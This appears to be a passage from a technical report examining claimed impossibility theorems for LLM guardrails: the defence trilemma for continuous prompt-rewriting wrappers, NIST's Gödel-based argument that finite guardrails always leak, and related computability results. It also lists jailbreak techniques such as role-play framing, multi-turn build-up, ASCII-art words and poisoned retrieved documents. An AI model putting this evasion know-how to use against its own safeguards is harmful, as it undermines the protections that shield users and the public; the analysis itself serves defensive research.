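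The forecasts assume that future prompts come from the same distribution as the test prompts, so they concern coverage in measure. An attacker who adjusts each prompt based on the model's previous replies changes that distribution, and Jones and colleagues did not test how accurate their forecasts are in that case.

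## The defence trilemma: what a continuous rewriting of prompts cannot do

Munshi and colleagues mapped Llama-3-8B behind three defences and concluded that no continuous wrapper, which rewrites a prompt before the model sees it, can erase a basin. They base this on a theorem by Bhatt and colleagues that no wrapper can be continuous, leave every safe prompt unchanged and push every prompt's harm score strictly below the threshold. Bhatt and colleagues call this the defence trilemma, because a wrapper can have any two of these properties but not all three. The theorem is true, but it implies that basins persist only under further assumptions, either about the shape of the safe region or about how steeply the harm score rises.

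### The theorem and its proof

D(x) is the wrapper's rewrite of input x, so the score after the defence is f(D(x)). Here an input is safe if its score is below τ and fails if its score is above τ. An input that scores exactly τ is neither safe nor a failure.

Assume that f is continuous, that both safe and failing inputs exist, and that the input space is connected, meaning that it doesn't fall into separate pieces. (The theorem also requires any two different inputs to have neighbourhoods that don't overlap, which is true wherever one can measure distance.) Suppose that the wrapper is continuous, so similar prompts get similar rewrites, and that it leaves every safe input unchanged. The proof has five steps:

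1. Every safe input has only safe inputs immediately around it, because f is continuous.
2. The safe inputs can't also include every point that they come arbitrarily close to. If they did, they would form a separate piece, and the space is connected. So there is an input z that isn't safe but has safe inputs arbitrarily close to it.
3. Those neighbours all score below τ, so z can't score above τ. Since z isn't safe either, f(z) = τ.
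4. The wrapper leaves the neighbours unchanged. If it moved z, it would tear z away from them, so by continuity D(z) = z.
5. The score of z after the defence is therefore still τ, which is not strictly below the threshold.

On the example curve, where the basin runs from 0.389 to 0.881, z can be either end of the basin.

Bhatt and colleagues use small counterexamples to show that the theorem needs each of its assumptions. If the space consists of two isolated inputs, one safe and one failing, a wrapper can send both to the safe one. If the wrapper may jump, it can leave inputs below the threshold unchanged and send all others to one harmless input. If it may change safe inputs, it can be continuous and complete by replacing every prompt with the same harmless one, but this makes it useless.

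They also checked their roughly 360 theorems with Lean, a program that verifies every step of a proof. This makes errors in the derivations very unlikely, but Lean can't check whether a language model and its defences meet the theorems' assumptions.

### An input exactly at the threshold

As a worked illustration, take the inputs from 0 to 1 with f(x) = x and τ = 0.5, and use the wrapper

D(x) = min(x, 0.5).

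The defence leaves every safe input unchanged and moves every failing input to 0.5. It is continuous because inputs just above 0.5 move only slightly. After the defence is applied, no input scores above the threshold, so coverage is full. The theorem still holds, since the input 0.5 keeps its score of 0.5, but the defence removes the basin, which took up half of the space and reached a score of 1.

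The theorem on its own therefore rules out very little. It implies that some input ends up exactly at the threshold, but whether this matters depends on what a reply with that score contains. Bhatt and colleagues acknowledge this and advise developers to set the threshold τ so that a reply scoring τ is harmless, such as a polite refusal.

A version of the theorem also covers wrappers that may alter safe prompts, provided that each safe prompt's score changes by at most ε. Some input must then end up with a score of at least τ − ε. In the illustration, min(x, 0.49) changes the scores of safe inputs by less than 0.01 and brings every score down to 0.49 or lower. A developer who tolerates changes that small can therefore have the complete defence that the theorem rules out when safe prompts must stay unchanged.

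### Basins that no continuous wrapper can erase

The result is different if safe inputs lie on both sides of a basin, as they do on the example curve. A continuous, utility-preserving wrapper has to leave 0.389 and 0.881 unchanged. Its output can't jump, so it has to pass through every value between them. Every failing input in the basin, including 2/3 with its maximum score of 1, is therefore the wrapper's output for some input.

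In a two-dimensional example, the inputs form a square containing a disc of failing inputs surrounded by safe ones. Every point on the disc's rim has safe inputs arbitrarily close to it, so the wrapper has to leave the whole rim in place. The no-retraction theorem, a classical result in topology, rules out any continuous map that sends the whole disc to its rim while keeping every rim point fixed, much as a drumskin cannot be pulled entirely onto its frame without tearing.

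Every failing input in the disc, including the worst one, is the wrapper's rewrite of some input. If the wrapper never produced some failing input p in the disc, a second map could push every other point in the disc directly away from p to the rim, and every point outside the disc straight in to the rim. Applying the wrapper and then this second map would do what the no-retraction theorem forbids.

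The ring of safe inputs is essential here. If the failing region touches the edge of the square, as in the illustration with min(x, 0.5), a wrapper can move the failing inputs to the border with the safe region. The shape of the whole space matters too. On the surface of a ball, a wrapper could fold a small failing cap onto the rest of the surface, which is safe, even though safe inputs surround the cap.

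A wrapper can shrink a basin that it cannot erase, so coverage by volume can improve greatly even though full coverage remains impossible. Let K be the wrapper's Lipschitz constant, the greatest factor by which it can stretch the distance between two inputs. A wrapper with K = 2 can stretch the inner half of the disc, measured by radius, over the whole disc and send the rest of the disc to the rim. Only the inner half, a quarter of the disc's area, still fails. In ten dimensions, the same wrapper would cut the volume of a failing ball to 1/1,024 of the original. An attacker who knew how the wrapper worked could still aim for the centre.

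The argument also depends on the wrapper returning safe prompts word for word. Bhatt and colleagues prove that boundary fixation, their name for the basic theorem, still holds if a wrapper only has to preserve the *scores* of safe inputs, so some input still ends up at exactly τ. The result about the disc, however, no longer holds. Suppose the score depends only on the distance from the disc's centre. A wrapper can then move every safe input to the point at the same distance on one fixed ray, and everything in the disc to the point where that ray crosses the rim. This map is continuous and preserves every safe score, and afterwards nothing fails. It might be useless in practice, because if direction stood for a prompt's subject, every safe request would become a request about one subject. But real paraphrasers do reword safe prompts, and nobody has proved that a paraphraser that keeps their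 meaning would have to leave such a basin in place.

### How steep the harm score has to be

Bhatt and colleagues prove two stronger theorems, which use rates of change instead of shapes. Both start from the input z that the wrapper leaves at the threshold.

Let L be the Lipschitz constant of the harm score, and let x be an input at distance d from z. The wrapper leaves z in place and stretches distances by at most K, so D(x) lies within Kd of z. The score can differ from τ by at most L per unit of that distance, so

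f(D(x)) ≥ τ − LKd.

This gives a lower bound on the defended score, but the bound is below the threshold, so it doesn't show that any input fails. Bhatt and colleagues add that a band of inputs scoring between τ − ε and τ has positive measure and stays near the threshold. But all of these inputs, except those scoring exactly τ, were already safe, and the wrapper leaves them unchanged because utility preservation requires it to.

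The other theorem does identify failing inputs. It uses a third constant, ℓ, which is the greatest change in score per unit of distance between an input and its own rewrite. While L covers every direction, ℓ covers only the moves that this particular wrapper makes, so ℓ is at most L. The argument is again short:

1. D(x) is within Kd of z, and z is at distance d from x, so the wrapper moves x by at most (K + 1)d.
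2. Moving x that far lowers its score by at most ℓ(K + 1)d.
3. If f(x) is above τ + ℓ(K + 1)d, x therefore still fails after the defence.

Let G be the slope of the harm score at z in the direction in which it rises fastest. If

G > ℓ(K + 1),

the score climbs away from z faster than the wrapper can pull it down, so some inputs near z meet the condition in step 3. They form an open set, which has positive measure. *T3 · Persistent Unsafe Region*, a page of the project's documentation, describes the wrapper's limit as a cone of slope ℓ(K + 1) with its tip at z. Any part of the harm score that rises above the cone survives.

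If G = 5, ℓ = 1 and K = 1, an input 0.05 from z in the steepest direction scores about τ + 0.25. The wrapper can move it by at most 0.1 and so lower its score by at most 0.1, so it still scores at least about 0.15 above the threshold.

The weakness is that ℓ depends on the wrapper. K is at least 1 because the wrapper leaves safe inputs unchanged, so the condition requires ℓ to be less than half of G. It therefore holds only if the wrapper moves prompts mostly in directions where the score hardly changes. If a wrapper moves prompts in the direction where the score falls fastest, ℓ is close to G and the theorem doesn't apply to it. In the illustration with min(x, 0.5), G, ℓ and K all equal 1, so the condition fails because 1 is not greater than 2. Bhatt and colleagues note that the condition can never hold if ℓ = L. The theorem shows that some continuous wrappers must fail, but not that all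 of them do.

The paper presents the choice of K as a dilemma. If K is below G/ℓ − 1, a failing region persists. If K is at or above that value, the bound is too loose to rule out a successful defence. Only the first case is bad for a developer. The paper also recommends making the harm score smoother to reduce ℓ, but that lowers G as well. If both fall by the same factor, G/ℓ − 1 stays the same. Lowering ℓ alone would enlarge the region that must survive under the theorem.

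The paper estimates the values 5, 1 and 1 for Llama-3-8B from the published map, assuming a hypothetical defence that moves each failing point to the nearest safe one. But the estimates contradict that assumption. Such a defence leaves nothing above the threshold, whereas by the theorem any wrapper with those three constants leaves something above it. The most likely mistake is the value of ℓ, because the shortest way out of a basin is usually across its border, where the score changes fastest.

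### "Zero violations" on Llama-3-8B

In the earlier paper, Munshi and colleagues report a direct test. For each defence on Llama-3-8B, they estimated the constants and compared the defended scores with a floor of τ − LK times the distance to the nearest safe input. They found no violations and took this as confirmation that basins persist.

They put L at 6.75 and K at 13.14 for the constitutional rewriter, 21.39 for the perplexity filter and 22.95 for the paraphraser. Neighbouring cells of their map are 0.04 apart. If they measured distance on the map, the floor one cell away from a safe input is

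0.5 − 6.75 × 13.14 × 0.04 ≈ −3.05

for the rewriter and about −5.7 for the paraphraser. Harm scores run from 0 to 1, so no reply could have violated the bound. A defence that had made every cell perfectly safe would also have produced zero violations.

The paper states the condition G > ℓ(K + 1) too, but it defines G differently, as the gap between the threshold and the lowest score in a basin. This gap is a difference between scores, while ℓ(K + 1) is a slope, so the comparison mixes units. The gap would also be zero for a continuous score, because scores approach the threshold at a basin's edge. The paper gives G as 0.375 and doesn't report ℓ. If 0.375 were a slope, the condition would hold for the rewriter only if ℓ were below 0.027, which means that moving a prompt across the full width of the map would change its score by less than 0.03.

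The three defences don't fit the theorem well either. A perplexity filter normally blocks any text past a cut-off, so it isn't continuous, and a paraphraser rewords safe prompts as well as harmful ones. The cells that still failed with these defences in place therefore don't confirm the theorem.

### Moving points on a map of GPT-3.5 Turbo

Bhatt and colleagues ran a more careful test on a map of GPT-3.5 Turbo with 82 filled cells, 66 of which fail. Their program takes a finished map and moves its points according to some rule, without rewriting any prompts. It then computes which cells must survive under the theorem and compares them with the cells that do survive.

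The main test used the identity defence, which leaves every prompt unchanged. With ℓ = 0, the theorem predicts that every cell scoring above τ will still score above τ. The prediction matched in all 66 cells, and in all 7 cells of two smaller maps. It would have matched on any map, because the predicted set and the surviving set have the same definition.

To get an informative test, they designed an "oblique" defence. They fitted a smooth surface to the scores and moved each point at 89.5 degrees to the direction of steepest descent, so less than 1% of each move went downhill. This kept ℓ to 0.86, so with K = 1.05 and G = 23.6, the condition G > ℓ(K + 1) holds easily. The theorem predicted that 3 cells would survive the defence, and all 3 did, along with 65 others. Since 68 of the 82 cells survived, 3 cells picked at random would all have been among them 57% of the time.

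The oblique defence also violates the theorem's requirement that a defence preserve utility by leaving safe prompts unchanged. It moved all 82 cells, although only 66 were failing. At least some of the other 16 must have been safe, because Bhatt and colleagues calculated G by comparing safe cells with failing ones. The number of failing cells rose from 66 to 68, so if both counts use the same scores, the defence caused at least two cells to fail that hadn't been failing before.

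The theorem also needs to start from an input z that scores exactly τ, but the closest boundary cell on the map is 0.375 away from the threshold. Bhatt and colleagues expect this gap to vanish on a finer grid, but it would do so only if the harm score is continuous, which the map can't establish.

They then tried defences that move each failing cell towards safety by a limited number of grid steps:

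| Greatest move, in grid steps | K | Cells still failing |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (identity) | 1.00 | 66 |
| 1 | 3.61 | 55 |
| 2 | 3.61 | 47 |
| 3 | 4.00 | 29 |
| 5 | 8.60 | 3 |
| 8 | 8.60 | 0 |
| 12 | 8.60 | 0 |

With a reach of eight steps, no failing cells remain. For these defences ℓ equals L, so the theorem makes no useful prediction. Its formula still picked out one cell each time, the stand-in for z, and that cell no longer failed. The paper reasonably doesn't count this as a counterexample, because the theorem doesn't cover wrappers that move z.

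Bhatt and colleagues attribute the success of these defences to discontinuity, but 82 separate points can't show that a map is discontinuous. The Tietze extension theorem guarantees that some continuous map of the whole square agrees with the eight-step defence on every filled cell. Bhatt and colleagues use the same theorem to turn a finite table of scores into a continuous surface. A continuous wrapper could therefore have removed every failure on the cells they measured. Whether it could also leave alone every *unmeasured* point that counts as safe depends on how one fills in the surface between the cells.

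### The version for finite sets of prompts

Prompts are separate strings of tokens, so the input z that the trilemma provides may be a point in the coordinate space that doesn't correspond to any prompt. Bhatt and colleagues therefore prove a discrete version, which needs no notion of closeness. If a wrapper on a finite set of prompts leaves the safe ones unchanged and never gives two prompts the same rewrite, every prompt that scored τ or more still does after rewriting.

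Suppose the wrapper rewrites a harmful prompt u into a safe prompt s. It leaves s unchanged because s is already safe, so u and s both come out as s. Any such wrapper that makes every prompt safe must therefore merge some of them.

*Discrete Impossibility*, another page of the documentation, uses this to answer the objection that the trilemma depends on treating prompts as continuous. The answer is weak because it replaces continuity with a property that developers have little reason to want. A wrapper that turns every harmful request into "Hello" makes all prompts safe and leaves the safe ones unchanged. It does lose information, since the model can't tell a greeting from a request for malware, so any system that logs attacks has to read the prompt before the wrapper changes it. Bhatt and colleagues make this point themselves, and they describe the merging as how such a defence works.

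*Geometric Limits of Defense Design* (2026), the summary that accompanies the proofs, claims more broadly that a utility-preserving defence must leave some unsafe input unchanged if it has any feature that stops the set of unchanged inputs from being exactly the set of safe inputs. This is true by definition. A utility-preserving defence leaves every safe input unchanged, so if the two sets differ, the extra unchanged inputs must be unsafe. The claim doesn't cover the wrapper that answers every harmful request with "Hello", which has no such feature.

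### Randomness, conversations and tools

Bhatt and colleagues extend boundary fixation to three more settings. One is a random wrapper, which can rewrite the same prompt in different ways, so they consider the average score of its rewrites. If this average varies continuously and equals the original score on safe inputs, it equals τ for some input that originally scored τ. The rewrites of that input either score τ with probability one or sometimes score above τ. If τ is 0.5, for example, half of them could score 0.3 and the other half 0.7, so half would fail. As before, the theorem does not cover inputs deep inside a basin.

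The paper applies the theorem separately to each turn of a conversation, so each turn has an input that stays at the threshold. This result doesn't show that an attacker can build up a harmful reply over several turns.

The third setting is an AI agent that passes a prompt through a chain of tools. If each of ten tools can double the distance between two inputs, the chain can stretch it by a factor K of 2¹⁰, or 1,024. A larger K lowers the bound τ − LKd and leaves more room for a defence to succeed, although the paper describes this growth as making failures worse with depth. Boundary fixation for the chain also requires the tools to return every safe input unchanged, which a search engine or a code interpreter wouldn't do.

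### Defences the theorem does not cover

Bhatt and colleagues are explicit about the limits of their result. Their paper and *Limitations & Counter-examples* exempt the following:

- training the model to behave safely, or changing its architecture;
- blocklists, keyword filters and classifiers that give a yes-or-no verdict;
- filters on the model's output;
- combinations of several defences, and review by people;
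- thresholds that vary with the input;
- systems that can reject or redirect a prompt instead of passing on a rewritten one.

This list includes most of what developers use to protect chatbots. But the paper's introduction gives classifiers that flag suspicious prompts as an example of the wrappers it studies. The theorem doesn't apply to these classifiers if the system blocks the prompts they flag.

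The theorem doesn't cover refusal because a refusal isn't a prompt. Covering it would require adding "refused" to the possible outputs as a point separate from all the prompts. A continuous map can't send part of a connected space to that point and the rest to the prompts, since its outputs would then be in two separate pieces. Any filter that refuses some prompts and passes others is therefore discontinuous. Bhatt and colleagues list such a hard rejecter as the result of giving up continuity and keeping the other two properties.

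A defence loses little by giving up continuity. In the illustration with f(x) = x, a filter can refuse every input from 0.5 upwards and pass all the others, which are the safe ones, to the model unchanged. It treats 0.499 and 0.501 very differently, as would any rule with a cut-off between them. It is harder to tell which side of the cut-off a prompt is on. The trilemma takes the harm score as given and allows a wrapper to depend on it in any way, whereas a real filter has to estimate the score from the text before the model has replied.

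## The NIST proof from Gödel's incompleteness theorem

Apostol Vassilev, a senior scientist at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), argues for a limit that applies to every kind of guardrail, including filters that refuse prompts, which the defence trilemma doesn't cover. He released a preprint in December 2025 and published the final article in *IEEE Security & Privacy* on 14 May 2026. He extends Gödel's incompleteness theorem and concludes that any finite set of guardrails will let some adversarial prompt through. His proof for prompts of unlimited length works as a theorem about the lengths of computer programs, but the conclusion about guardrails doesn't follow from it.

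### What Vassilev and NIST claim

On 9 June 2026, NIST published an account of the proof for general readers. In it, Vassilev says that "there is no finite set of guardrails that is universally robust against adversarial prompts". He compares guardrails to the axioms of a mathematical theory. Mathematicians can add axioms to deal with problems, but new problems appear, and he expects the same of guardrails.

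NIST concludes that developers should stop treating security as something they can finish. Vassilev recommends a defence with three elements:

- Red teams, who attack a system on its developer's behalf, constantly look for new adversarial prompts.
- Developers keep updating the guardrails against the prompts that the red teams find.
- Operators prepare to limit the damage and recover quickly when an attack succeeds.

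The aim is to make new attacks cost more than attackers can afford.

The preprint's abstract presents the result as an extension of Gödel's theorem to AI. The abstract of Vassilev's published article no longer mentions Gödel and refers only to "information-theoretic limitations". NIST's later account still relies on Gödel throughout.

### Incompleteness, from Gödel to Chaitin

In the early twentieth century, several prominent mathematicians hoped to derive all of mathematics from a small set of axioms. Kurt Gödel showed in 1931 that this is impossible. Take any system of axioms and rules that includes basic arithmetic and whose proofs a program can check. If the system is consistent, meaning that it never proves both a statement and its opposite, there is a statement that it can neither prove nor refute. (Gödel's original version needed a slightly stronger assumption than consistency, which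 Rosser removed in 1936.)

Gödel's example amounts to "this statement has no proof in the system". He coded sentences and proofs as numbers, which turns a claim about proofs into a claim about arithmetic. If the system proved the statement, it would have proved something false. A system that proves only truths therefore can't prove it, so the statement is true.

A finite set of rules can be complete. For example, a few axioms describe how the rational numbers are ordered: there is no smallest or largest one, and there is always another between any two. Together with the basic rules for "less than", these axioms can prove or disprove every first-order statement about the ordering. Gödel's theorem applies only to systems that can express enough arithmetic.

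Vassilev builds on another version of incompleteness, which Gregory Chaitin published in 1974. Chaitin's version uses the description length of a string of symbols, which is the length in bits of the shortest program that outputs the string and stops. A string of a million zeros has a very short description, because a short program can print zero a million times. A record of a million coin tosses almost never has a description much shorter than itself. There are fewer than 2^999,990 programs of at most 999,989 bits, and each outputs at most one string, so fewer than one in 1,000 strings of a million bits can have a description more than ten bits shorter than the string.

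Chaitin's argument resembles an old paradox about "the smallest positive whole number that no phrase of fewer than twenty words can name". That phrase has fifteen words, so it seems to name a number that no phrase under twenty words can name. Replacing phrases with programs turns the paradox into a proof. Let the checker be any sound program that accepts or rejects proposed proofs, and choose a number n, such as 20,000.

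1. Write a program that goes through all strings and all possible proofs, from the shortest upwards. It stops when the checker accepts a proof that some string x has a description longer than n bits, and then it outputs x.
2. Most of this program stays the same whatever n is. Suppose that this fixed part takes 10,000 bits. The number 20,000 takes another 15 bits, so the whole program has 10,015 bits.
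3. If the program ever stopped, it would output x, so x would have a description of at most 10,015 bits. But the checker would have accepted a proof that the description is longer than 20,000 bits. A sound checker can't accept a proof of something false.
4. The program therefore never stops, which means that the checker accepts no proof of this kind for any string.

Nearly all long strings need descriptions longer than 20,000 bits, so the checker fails to prove infinitely many truths. A larger checker might prove some of them, but by the same argument it also has a limit.

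### Vassilev's proof for prompts of any length

In the preprint, Vassilev considers an ideal AI system that accepts prompts of any length and has unlimited computing power. An organisation sets a policy, and he defines Γ as the set of prompts that the policy "deems unacceptable and blocks". His proof applies Chaitin's argument to this set:

1. Γ is infinite. If it were finite, it would have a longest prompt. An attacker could put a harmless request about the weather in front of it, followed by "Ignore this", which would give a longer prompt that is still unacceptable.
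2. Only finitely many programs have at most n bits. For infinitely many prompts x in Γ, it is therefore true that "every algorithm that outputs x is of length > n".
3. A search program goes through the prompts in Γ and all possible proofs until the checker accepts a proof of that statement for some x. It then outputs x.
4. The length of the search program grows only as the logarithm of n, so for large n it has fewer than n bits. If it output x, it would make the statement about x false, so it can never stop.
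5. If the checker could prove every true statement of this kind, the search would find one and stop. There must therefore be a true statement about a prompt in Γ that the checker can't prove.

The proof is sound as long as a program can list the prompts in Γ, which it can if Γ is the set of prompts the guardrails block. Vassilev then concludes that every policy will miss some adversarial prompts, which will cause the system to output information that attackers can misuse.

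He also applies the argument to all strings, not only those in Γ, and infers that AI systems, like people, will never prove certain truths. Chaitin's theorem supports this inference for any fixed, sound checker. It limits what the checker can prove about description lengths, even if the checker belongs to a very capable AI.

### Does the conclusion about guardrails follow?

Three days after NIST's account appeared, disesdi, who writes the AI security newsletter *Angles of Attack*, called the result "pure, logical, mathematical fact" and declared AI "unsecurable through guardrails". In the same post, disesdi promoted their own monitoring design as the only viable defence. No detailed criticism of the proof seems to have appeared by early October 2026, nor any defence of it by Vassilev, so the objections below come from examining the proof itself.

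The argument doesn't connect the statement that the checker can't prove to the claim that a prompt is harmful. When Vassilev introduces the checker, his example of a statement to verify is that x is an adversarial prompt that is unacceptable under the policy. In the proof, the statement is about the length of the programs that output x. These properties are unrelated, as the four prompts in the table show. The table uses the checker from the worked example, which can't prove that any description is longer than 20,000 bits, and a crude filter that blocks any prompt containing the word "bomb".

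| Prompt | Approximate description length | Is "longer than 20,000 bits" true? | Can the checker prove it? | Does the filter block the prompt? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A request for bomb-making instructions | A few hundred bits | No | No | Yes |
| The same request followed by 100,000 random letters | 470,000 bits | Yes | No | Yes |
| A short request for the same thing that avoids the word | A few hundred bits | No | No | No |
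| The reworded request followed by 100,000 random letters | 470,000 bits | Yes | No | No |

The filter blocks the second prompt even though the checker can't prove how long its description is. It misses the third, which has a short description. A filter needs to recognise the request in a prompt, but it doesn't have to prove anything about the shortest program that outputs the prompt.

The definition of Γ creates another problem. Γ contains only prompts that the policy blocks, so the policy blocks the prompt in the theorem, and nothing in the proof produces a prompt that the policy allows.

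One could try to repair this by letting Γ contain all harmful prompts, whether or not the guardrails block them. The search program would then have to go through every harmful prompt up to a given length, which requires a procedure that recognises exactly the harmful ones. Developers could use such a procedure as the filter, so on this reading the proof assumes that a perfect filter exists.

A policy that refuses every prompt shows most directly that the inference fails. Γ then contains all prompts, and every step of the proof still works, so the checker can't prove some truths about description lengths. Since the theorem holds even for this system, which no prompt gets through, it can't imply that every system has a prompt that evades its guardrails.

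The same is true of some useful systems. Suppose a bank's chatbot accepts only 1,000 approved questions, word for word, and gives an approved answer to each. It blocks infinitely many prompts, so Vassilev's theorem applies, but it accepts no harmful prompts. Its developers can prove this by reading the 1,000 questions and answers. That contradicts Vassilev's remark in NIST's account that nobody can ever claim to be robust against all adversarial prompts.

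Vassilev's theorems omit the usual requirement that guardrails admit every harmless prompt. They also don't prove that no program can decide whether a prompt is harmful, as Rice's theorem does for many properties of program behaviour. If both conditions held, every guardrail would have to admit some harmful prompt or block some harmless one.

The comparison with axioms is misleading too. If mathematicians add Gödel's unprovable statement as an axiom, the resulting system has a new unprovable statement. When a developer adds a rule that blocks one more harmful prompt, the rule doesn't make any other prompt harmful, so fewer harmful prompts are left to block. Retraining a model can create new failures, but this has nothing to do with incompleteness.

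Web Directions' *The Problem with “Mathematically Proven” Claims About LLMs* describes how claims about AI often go beyond what the theorems behind them prove, though it doesn't mention Vassilev. One example is a proof that language models must hallucinate, which defines "hallucination" as any failure to reproduce the output of a computable function. In all three of the essay's examples, the researchers qualified their results and other people dropped the qualifications. Vassilev, however, draws the broad conclusion himself, directly after stating his theorem.

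### Prompts that fit in a context window

Real models accept only a limited amount of text at once, called the context window. Vassilev therefore gives a second proof, for the finite set of blocked prompts that fit in the window. This proof has two cases.

If programs of at most n bits can output every blocked prompt, the statement "every algorithm that outputs x is of length > n" is false for each blocked prompt x. The checker accepts no proof of a false statement, and Vassilev counts this as satisfying the theorem. If some blocked prompt needs a longer program, he repeats the argument for unlimited prompts.

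The first case doesn't establish the theorem, which is that there is a *true* statement the checker can't prove. Any sound checker rejects false statements, even a checker that can prove every truth about the prompts in question.

This case is probably the relevant one in practice. At Vassilev's figure of four characters per token, a window of a million tokens holds about four million characters, or 32 million bits at eight bits per character. A program can output any prompt by containing it, so no prompt in the window has a description much longer than 32 million bits. The argument in the other case requires n to be at least the length of the search program, which contains the checker. Vassilev uses "checker" for guardrails in general, including safety classifiers. A classifier with eight billion parameters of 16 bits each takes up 128 billion bits. Unless someone could compress it about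 4,000-fold, any n large enough for the argument would make the statement false for every prompt in the window.

The finite theorem also has a counterexample, at least for statements about description length, which are the only ones the proof uses. If there are finitely many prompts and their description lengths have an upper limit, only finitely many of these statements are true. A finite, sound checker could have all of them as axioms and so prove every one, although nobody could compile the list in practice.

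The same reasoning applies to the guardrails. If the policy gives a definite verdict on every prompt in the window, a finite table of those verdicts would be a perfect filter. Nobody could build such a table, because there are far too many possible prompts. Vassilev observes that testing them all would take more resources than exist on Earth. This limit on resources is a good reason to doubt that anyone will achieve full coverage by listing prompts, but it does not depend on Gödel's theorem.

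Vassilev also assumes that there are far fewer guardrails than potentially adversarial prompts. The proof doesn't use this assumption, and the assumption alone wouldn't show that any prompt gets through, because one general rule can block any number of prompts. If each guardrail blocks only a single prompt, however, some potentially adversarial prompts will get through. *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (2026) similarly proves that a finite blacklist of programs misses some dangerous ones, because infinitely many programs behave in the same dangerous way.

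### The case for continual updating

Vassilev's practical advice is reasonable without the theorem. He lists ways in which attackers exploit ambiguity to get past guardrails:

- They hide a request in poetry, metaphor or a rare dialect.
- They present it as part of a story or a professional role-play.
- They build up to it over several messages, each of which refers to the model's earlier replies.
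- They draw the forbidden word as a picture made of keyboard characters.
- They use extreme politeness or emotional pleading, which contains no suspicious keywords.
- They put confusing material into documents that the system retrieves.

Some requests are ambiguous even to a careful reader. Vassilev's example is "Show me how people break encryption systems used by banks", which could come from a historian, a student of cryptography or a thief. A filter that has only the text must treat all three alike, so it will either help the thief or turn away the student. This limit on filters comes from missing information about the user, which more powerful proof methods wouldn't supply.

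These techniques are evidence that current guardrails have gaps and that attackers keep finding more. If a developer never updates a filter, an attack that works once will keep working. NIST adds that when attackers discover a weakness in one company's system, they usually soon exploit it in others that share it. These risks are reason enough to keep searching for attacks, fix the weaknesses found, and limit the damage when an attack succeeds.

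The theorem wouldn't support this advice even if the conclusion about guardrails followed. An updated policy is still a finite set of rules, so it would be just as vulnerable in principle as the old one. Vassilev recommends updates because they make attacks harder, since a prompt that worked against the old policy may fail against the new one. In this report's terms, that is coverage at a cost, and only measurements of how much work attackers need to do can show whether continual updates achieve it.

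### Other arguments from incompleteness

Chaitin-style arguments can lead to a less alarming conclusion than Vassilev's, which is that guardrails will admit something harmful. *Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity* (Hasan, 2026) argues that any fixed, sound verifier cannot certify policy-compliant instances whose Kolmogorov complexity (description length) exceeds some threshold. The failure here is not approving something safe, so a system that acts only on certified instances would lose usefulness but not security.

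Hasan's claim can't hold for every policy, because a simple program can certify that a text of any complexity contains no banned word. Hasan recommends supplying each instance with its own proof of compliance instead of relying on one verifier to find all the proofs.

An earlier paper, Qi and Han's *Gödel's Sentence Is An Adversarial Example But Unsolvable* (2020), connects Gödel directly with adversarial examples. It defines an adversarial example as an input on which two natural rules disagree even though both fit all the training labels.

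Qi and Han first illustrate their argument with a collection of logical formulas, with millions in each of two classes. The formulas in one class are true whatever their variables stand for and provable from four particular axioms, so the labels fit both "true" and "provable". Peirce's law, ((p → q) → p) → p, is true but not provable from those axioms, so the data don't determine its label. Qi and Han apply the same reasoning to Gödel's sentence in arithmetic. Adding it to the data as a new axiom only produces another sentence that is true but unprovable. They conclude that neither more data nor a better learning algorithm can remove all adversarial examples.

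This conclusion depends on their definition, which doesn't require any model to make a mistake. Peirce's law has two variables, so a four-row truth table shows whether it is true, and a short program can check every formula of this kind without error. Peirce's law still counts as an "adversarial example" because the developers' intended rule can't be inferred from the data. Qi and Han reply that no program can recognise in general whether a learning algorithm has found the intended rule. That limits what developers can check, but the model may still be right on every input.

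No program can correctly label every arithmetical sentence as true or false. Any classifier that always gives an answer must mislabel some sentences, so full coverage is impossible for this task. To extend this result to chatbots, one would have to show that deciding whether a prompt is harmful is at least as hard as deciding arithmetical truth.

In the draft *A Non-Formulable Theorem*, the independent researcher Buono (2026) makes a much broader claim about "finite syntactic systems", which consist of finitely many symbols, starting expressions and rules for rewriting expressions. He argues that if such a system is consistent and can encode statements about itself, it cannot derive a certain statement about its own limits. He applies this to firewalls, virus scanners, content filters, program verifiers and language models.

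His basic example is a pair of rules for adding whole numbers. One rewrites 0 + x as x, and the other moves "the successor of" outside a sum. If a and b are new symbols that neither rule mentions, the rules can't turn a + b into b + a, although the two sums are equal for all whole numbers. He is right about this limit of the two rules, but the general argument has serious errors.

Buono states that a program can always decide whether a given statement can be derived in a system, because it can list all derivations. No program can decide this for a consistent system with as much arithmetic as his theorem requires. Listing derivations will eventually produce one for the statement if it exists, but if none exists, the program may search forever.

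He also argues that a system can't prove that some expression is beyond the reach of its rules, because rules act on expressions, not on themselves. But the theorem assumes the system can encode its own rules as numbers, so comparing one expression with a finite list of rules is a finite calculation. A system with enough arithmetic can prove the result of any such calculation.

The security claims would fail even if the theorem were correct. Buono assumes that a security system passes any input that none of its rules flags, but many firewalls block everything that no rule explicitly allows. Such a firewall can keep an attacker out even though its rules can't express any theorem about the firewall's blind spots.

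## The rulebook theorem: what computability rules out for gatekeepers of programs

A firewall that blocks everything it has no rule for may also block harmless traffic. In *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, Tomás Pérez-Acle proves a similar result for computer programs. His gatekeeper checks the code of small programs from an AI agent and decides whether each may run. If it never admits a forbidden program, it must reject some permitted ones. Unlike Vassilev's theorem, Pérez-Acle's includes a requirement to let harmless cases through, and his conclusion does follow.

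### The halting problem and Rice's theorem

Some programs finish and others run forever. The halting problem is to determine whether any given program will finish on any given input. Alan Turing proved in 1936, in a slightly different form, that no program can do this correctly in every case. Suppose a program D could. Then we could write a program G that takes another program's code and uses D to predict whether that program would stop if given its own code as input. G runs forever if D predicts that the program would stop, and stops if D predicts that it would run forever. When G is given its own code, it does the opposite of what D predicts, so D is wrong about G.

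Anyone can confirm that a program stops by running it until it does, but running a program can't confirm that it never stops. People can still prove this for particular programs, such as a loop that adds 1 to a counter and has no exit. But no procedure can confirm every program that never stops without also wrongly confirming some that do. If such a procedure existed, running it alongside the program itself would always reveal whether the program stops.

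Rice's theorem, from 1953, extends this to almost any question about what programs do. If a property depends only on the function a program computes, and some programs have it while others don't, then no program can correctly decide, for every program, whether that program has the property. One such property is returning the square of every number. The theorem doesn't cover properties of a program's text, such as having at most 100 lines, which a program can check by counting.

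### "Solve this puzzle, then open the safe"

Pérez-Acle calls the forbidden operation "opening the safe", and a program is safe if it never does this. Programs have unlimited time and memory, and the gatekeeper may analyse and run them with no time limit. It uses two finite rulebooks, a permissive one that certifies programs as safe and a prohibitive one that certifies them as unsafe. Every verdict must come with a certificate, though the search for a certificate may never end.

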